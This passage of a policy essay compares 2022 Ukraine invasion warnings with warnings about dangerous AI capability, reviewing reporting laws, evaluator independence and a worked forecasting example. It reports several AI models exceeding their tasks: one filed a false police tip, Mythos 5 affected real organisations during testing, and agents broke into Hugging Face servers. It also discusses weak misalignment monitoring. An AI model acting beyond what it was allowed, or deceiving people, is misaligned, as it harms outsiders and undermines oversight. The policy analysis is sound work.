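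The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a delayed security repair. After an outside audit in 2024, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but found no way to do it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, the team worked by consensus, and the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure. The lack of a known attack seems to have reassured the team, much as the lack of an invasion order reassured governments in 2022.

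AI-assisted research found the missing attack. On 11 August a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to take control of a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation and its partners arranged to give large web hosts the fixes in secret before publishing them on 22 October. Staying silent was also risky, because three teams had found the flaw within two weeks and a hostile team might find it too.

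On 20 October the reference numbers of the PHP flaws began circulating online. People everywhere started hunting for the flaws, as Clint Gibler of OpenAI recalls in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), and PHP brought the release of its fix forward by a day. Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. On the morning of the release, Chainguard, a software distributor, published the fix more than six hours early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it. The leaked reference numbers were enough to start a search for the flaws, whereas the date of 16 February, leaked in 2022, damaged Washington's credibility but gave Russia no military help.

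Secrecy had already partly failed. Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Attackers can also use the fixes. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

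Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities closed some websites too. Arghire reported mass activity soon after the release, but Whittaker, writing nine days after it, had seen no initial wave of mass hacks. Both reports could be true if most of the early activity was scanning or failed attempts. Whittaker thinks the secret preparation largely worked, and that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. In November, PHP had to correct its incomplete first fix and patch other critical flaws, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 3 December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

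### Is one war a guide to AI at all?

A critic could accept all of this and still reject the comparison, because Ukraine is a single war and anyone who picks it as a model already knows that the warning came true. The lesson of Iraq in 2003 would be to distrust confident claims from people with an interest in them. American agencies had also heard many false alarms about North Korea before the real attack of 1950. People who fear AI can choose Ukraine and others can choose Iraq, but neither case shows how often warnings about AI are right. The critic could add that software security has its own long record of flaws, fixes and attacks, which resembles the Mythos case far more closely than an invasion does.

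The invasion is evidence about how governments handle warnings, but it should not make anyone more confident that a particular AI warning is true. The evidence on how governments handle warnings also comes from more than one case. The Hague study covered 22 governments, though they talked to one another and so were not independent cases. Nicoll had found mirror-imaging (assuming that an adversary thinks as you do) and a reluctance to drop first assessments in much older crises.

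Officials who receive a warning about an AI model could also repeat some of the mistakes of 2022. Officials treated "unlikely" as if it meant that preparation was unnecessary. Analysts let their view of how a war would go determine their judgment of whether it would start, and allies could easily count several governments reading the same files as several sources. Advice about blood supplies or planned attack dates does not apply to AI, because it depends on an army having to move.

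The events of 2026 limit even this reply. Most governments quickly believed the warning about Mythos but struggled with access and with how strongly to react. So the record of software security is probably a better guide than Ukraine to warnings about hacking. The Ukrainian case is likely to be more useful for warnings about biology or a model's own tendencies, where there are few past cases and much of the evidence will stay hidden.

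## Building a warning system for dangerous AI capability

Most laws that require AI developers to report to a government apply only after something has gone wrong. A warning has to come earlier, when a test shows that a model could do serious harm but nobody has yet used it that way. By December 2026, developers in Europe and California had to report several kinds of incidents within days, but few rules covered such test results, and almost no officials had to respond to a report.

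### Who must tell whom

| Channel | Who tells whom | Deadline | Must the receiver answer? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, very large models | Developer to the European Commission | Two weeks | The Commission decides the model's legal status | In force |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Developer to the Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No | In force, with fines since August |
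| California's SB 53, incidents | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | It must review the report but need not reply | In force since January |
| SB 53, risks from a developer's own use of its models | Large developer to the same office | Every three months | No | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act, incidents | Developer to a new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | No | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
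| Britain's AISI | Developers that choose to give access | None | No | Voluntary |
| US government, including CAISI | Developers that choose to offer a model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | No | Voluntary |
| International network of institutes | Institutes to one another | None | No | Voluntary |

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Training effort is a rough guide to ability, as a troop count is a rough guide to an army's strength, and a developer can report it without having tested the model. A voluntary code of practice goes further. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to report an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and to send the AI Office a safety report on each model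 above this threshold, normally by the day of release. The commitment to send safety reports comes closer than any other channel to a duty to report a dangerous ability, but a report can arrive too late for anyone to prepare.

California's law applies to four kinds of incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that hurts someone, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. None of these covers a test showing that a model could help build a weapon. A developer might include such a finding in its summaries of risk from internal use of its models, but these are three months apart, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, so a result found the day after one summary might not be reported until the next.

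An incident report must include the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. It need not include how likely the event is to recur or who should prepare. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that state officials may, but need not, pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The bill also exempts the reports from California's public records law, according to a copy at the law firm Sidley.

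New York will allow three days to report an incident and California allows fifteen, but both require the same information, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's new office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, Davis Polk writes. No comparable federal duty exists yet. The federal government could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an order targeting state regulation of AI days before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

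All of these deadlines share a weakness that shortening them would not fix, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police staff marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. The tip hurt nobody, so SB 53 probably did not cover it. Even for a more serious event, California's 15 days would have started only when Anthropic found it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay. A badly configured Anthropic test let a model into an outsider's system in January, and the company discovered this only in August.

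Testing institutes can find problems that a developer has missed, but they depend on goodwill. On 4 August, AISI published a report on its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, so it had helped to create the incident that it then voluntarily reported. The international network of such institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, has run joint tests, but no member has to tell the others about an alarming result.

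### Eight rules from the failures of 2022

**A warning system should have thresholds and indicators set in advance.** In January 2022 French officers sharply raised their estimate of the Russian army but still forecast that it would not invade. If they had listed in autumn 2021 which findings would change their forecast, they would have had to reopen it. For an AI model, the equivalent of such a finding is a specified score on a specified set of tasks.

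Some of the thresholds that developers publish leave much room for argument. One that Hersman quotes covers models that would substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts could read the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached it. Something similar happened with the automation of AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons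 to revise a threshold, but it should keep publishing results against the old one for a while, so that readers can tell whether the model has changed or only the threshold.

A crude threshold is often better than a subtle one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts estimated how a crisis might escalate. The organisers counted any nuclear detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use. They admitted that this was unsatisfactory because it put a test over an Arctic sea in the same category as a strike on Kyiv, but everyone could apply it in the same way.

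**A second, independent test should check the first.** British agreement added less to the American warning in 2022 than it seemed to, because the two governments shared so much intelligence. A second evaluator should write its own tasks and use its own staff. Involving outsiders can itself help, since Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records to share with METR. But the evaluators have ties to one another too. METR lists AISI as a partner, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium set up by the US government. If all three bodies endorsed METR's result, a minister would still be relying on one evaluation.

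**Probability words should have a stated meaning.** Norway warned of a "real risk" of invasion, and readers had to guess what probability that meant. Words for small risks are even less precise. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a given person in London in the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 to 0.02 per cent, a four-million-fold difference, yet all eight could have agreed that the risk was "very low". Warnings should therefore give a number beside each probability word. Numbers would also cover the gap that the British scale leaves between "highly likely" and "almost certain".

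**Forecasts should estimate the chance of an event separately from its impact.** French officials judged whether a war would start by how badly they thought it would go. For an AI model there are at least three questions: whether the ability is real, how likely someone is to use it for harm within a stated period, and how much damage that would do. The people who run the tests can answer the first, but may know too little about criminals or hospitals to answer the others. The Carnegie workshops similarly broke escalation into steps and asked participants for the chance of each step, given that the previous one had happened. But the organisers did not set a fixed time frame, which the professional forecasters among the participants had expected.

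**Governments can agree on preparations for each range of probability.** Ukraine's mobilisation plan needed six weeks, but the government seems not to have agreed on a point at which to start it. Officials can calculate the action threshold for each step (its cost divided by the loss it would avert) before anyone is frightened or under pressure from investors. The Commerce Department had no such thresholds when it imposed its export controls in June 2026.

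**Warnings need a receiver who must reply.** Nobody in Kyiv had to tell the Americans what they had done about Burns's warning of an attack on Hostomel airport, or why they had done nothing. A named official, with a named deputy, should have to answer each AI warning in writing within two days. SB 53 already has a similar rule inside companies, where large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger and must send monthly updates to the person who reported it. The state office that receives incident reports does not have to update the people who file them.

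A channel for warnings is also useless if people are afraid to use it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the company's safety committees a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter, and believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead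 of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Neither side has published what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A written list of what an evaluator may receive, and from whom, would have let OpenAI point to the item on the list if the company is right, and would have protected the researchers if they are. SB 53 protects safety staff who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. METR is none of these, so the law does not settle the matter.

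**A warning system should record dissent.** In late 2021 Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, expected a wider attack than the General Staff was planning for. A minister who read only the agreed view would not have known this. METR (2026) set a useful precedent in May, when it published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, with the differences between them. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed on the report's own evidence. It criticised a small staff survey and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The Carnegie workshops protected dissent by having people write down their estimates before the discussion without announcing them.

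**Past warnings should be scored publicly.** Allies who doubted the Americans in 2022 cited Iraq and Kabul, two memorable cases, but nobody could look up how often American warnings had come true. For AI, a public register could list each warning with its probability, the date by which it could be judged, and the result. California's emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of incidents every year from 2027, but this would show only how much harm had occurred, not whether anyone had foreseen it.

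### Would a fusion centre do the job?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American states and cities set up "fusion centers", offices in which local police and federal agencies pool information about threats. Hersman proposes one for AI that would connect the government with the companies that build frontier models. She notes that several think tanks have made related suggestions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information about AI risk, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers.

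Hersman's best argument concerns biology. A developer may know that its model can help someone make a pathogen, and an intelligence agency may know that a particular group is trying to make one. Neither can estimate the danger alone. Secrecy separates them, and they have no established way to share such information. She points out that organisations dealing with cyberattacks already have some ways to share unclassified information. Setting up a similar system for biology in the middle of a crisis would take weeks, and there might not be that much time.

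Trust is the first difficulty, and Hersman accepts that the episode in June damaged it. She says the government's use of its controls seemed "punitive and arbitrary". A company that reports an alarming result to an office close to the Commerce Department might lose its product the following evening, and the next company would test less or write less down. American aviation solved a similar problem in 1976 by having NASA, which does not punish pilots, collect their confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator does not see who sent them.

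The older fusion centres are also a discouraging precedent. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2012 that their reports were often late or of poor quality and had contributed little to counterterrorism. An office where everyone reads the same file tends to produce a single view. The office would also be American, so allies might again receive conclusions without the evidence.

The proposal is still worth pursuing, but only for combining test results with secret intelligence. The centre should not run the tests, choose the penalties or speak for the evaluators. Hersman's warning about the next crisis would also apply to the centre, because people who have never worked together are unlikely to share their most sensitive secrets in the first week of an emergency.

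### One test result over fourteen days

The rules are easier to judge with an example, in which all the figures are invented. A developer plans to release a model on day 15. The agreed indicator is whether the model can take over a simulated hospital network, with defenders at work, in at least five of 20 attempts. Earlier models succeeded about once in 20 attempts, and a model no better than those would reach five successes by luck only about three times in a thousand. But the result could easily be a mistake, for example because the answers were in the training data or because somebody left the defences off.

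Before the test, forecasters write down a 20 per cent chance that the model has the ability. They also agree that a model with the ability would pass 90 per cent of the time, and that one without it would pass by mistake 15 per cent of the time.

Officials have agreed on two preparations in advance. They assume that a severe attack would cost 2 billion dollars and that, if the ability is real, releasing the model as planned carries a 10 per cent chance of one within six months. Privately warning hospitals would cost 2 million dollars and lower that chance by one percentage point, saving an expected 20 million, so it is worthwhile if the ability is at least 10 per cent likely to be real. Postponing the release by 30 days would cost 70 million and lower the chance by five points, saving an expected 100 million, so it is worthwhile if the ability is at least 70 per cent likely to be real.

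| Day | Event | Chance that the ability is real |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Forecasters record their estimate | 20% |
| 0 | The model succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts | 60% |
| 1 | The developer reports to the named official | 60% |
| 2 | The official replies, sends private warnings and picks a second evaluator | 60% |
| 8 | The second evaluator, using its own tasks, sees 6 successes in 20 | 88%, with one analyst at 55% |
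| 9 | The official asks for 20 more runs to settle the disagreement | 88%, with one analyst at 55% |
| 12 | The model succeeds in 5 of the 20 | 97%, with the same analyst at 83% |
| 13 | The developer postpones the release by 30 days | 97% |
| 14 | The official publishes the warning, the dissent and the date for scoring it | 97% |

A model with the ability would pass the first test 90 per cent of the time and one without it 15 per cent, so a pass is six times as likely if the ability is real. Odds of one to four become six to four, or 60 per cent, which is enough for the private warnings but not for the delay. The second evaluator's tasks are harder. A model with the ability would pass them 80 per cent of the time and one without it 16 per cent, a ratio of five, so a second pass raises the estimate to 88 per cent.

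The outcome here depends on the second evaluator's independence. If it had rerun the developer's tasks, it would have repeated most of the developer's mistakes. Suppose a repeat succeeds 95 times in 100 if the ability is real and 80 times in 100 if it isn't. The estimated probability that the ability is real would then have risen only from 60 to 64 per cent, still below the threshold for a delay.

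On day 8, one of the evaluator's analysts puts the chance that the model has the ability at 55 per cent, lower than her colleagues do, because staff had given the model a map of the network. Her estimate is below the threshold for a delay and theirs is above it, so the official can see that the disagreement affects the decision and that it is worth spending four days on more runs without the map. The model passes for a third time. That result is four times as likely if the ability is real as if it is not, and it raises even her estimate to 83 per cent.

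The warning on day 14 states the ability and the harm separately. The ability is almost certain, at 97 per cent. The chance of a severe attack within six months is about 4 per cent after the private warnings and the delay, down from about 10 per cent with the planned release. The official publishes the results but withholds the tasks because they could teach an attacker.

A common way to score the estimates is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so that zero is perfect. If outsiders confirm the ability after the release, the forecast of 97 per cent scores 0.001, the analyst's 83 per cent scores 0.03, and the 60 per cent of day 1 scores 0.16. If they find that the ability was never real, the 97 per cent forecast scores 0.94, and everyone can see the error. The forecast of harm is much harder to score, because the preparations change the outcome. If no hospital is attacked,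 the delay may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been a threat. A fair register would therefore score claims about ability one by one, and judge claims about harm only over many warnings.

### Too many alarms

People would soon stop reading warnings from a system that reacted to every passed test. Suppose developers run 50 such tests a year, the ability is real in five of them, and the pass rates are the same as in the example. Single passes would raise about eleven alarms a year, nearly seven of them false. If officials warned the public only after a second, independent pass, they would issue about five warnings, only one of them false.

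Every two years, the first test misses one real case, and the second would miss about one more that the first had caught. That is a reason to send private warnings when the first test detects a danger and public ones when the second confirms it. Little is lost if a hospital's security staff check their defences after a false alarm, but a minister who has announced two dangers that did not exist will find it hard to announce a third. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both use tasks that have leaked into training data, they will raise the same false alarms.

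### The companies' influence

Companies control most of what evaluators see. METR says that several developers have given it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's October review of Anthropic's August report relied only on the company's internal version, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but an evaluator that knows about a veto may soften its wording without being asked.

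Outside evaluators now get better terms of access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over what they published, the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported. But a company that grants such access can also withdraw it. Under a more durable arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the evaluator and pay it from that fund. The evaluator would have a legal right of access that no company could suspend after a bad review.

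Companies also help write the rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. It would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it not clearly better than passing nothing. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had done many things that cost it money, such as supporting SB 53 when that was politically risky and holding back Mythos, though he accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. His list is good evidence that the company has sometimes acted against its own interest, but it does not answer the worry about the bill, because the law would still apply long after the company's intentions or management had changed.

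### Secrecy

Some of the evidence will always stay hidden, sometimes for good reasons. METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety argument, but it is also a commercial one, and a reader can't tell how much each mattered. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

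This is better than what most allies had in 2022, when they couldn't tell how much was missing. But readers who know that something is missing still can't tell whether it would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against their instructions or purposes was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, and would have had no way of knowing it.

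Evaluators should therefore always say which way the withheld evidence points and how much their conclusion would change without it. A statement such as "The withheld evidence makes us more worried about monitoring" reveals no trade secret or attack method. AI developers seldom have secret agents to protect, as governments did in 2022, so they have less excuse for refusing to disclose this much.
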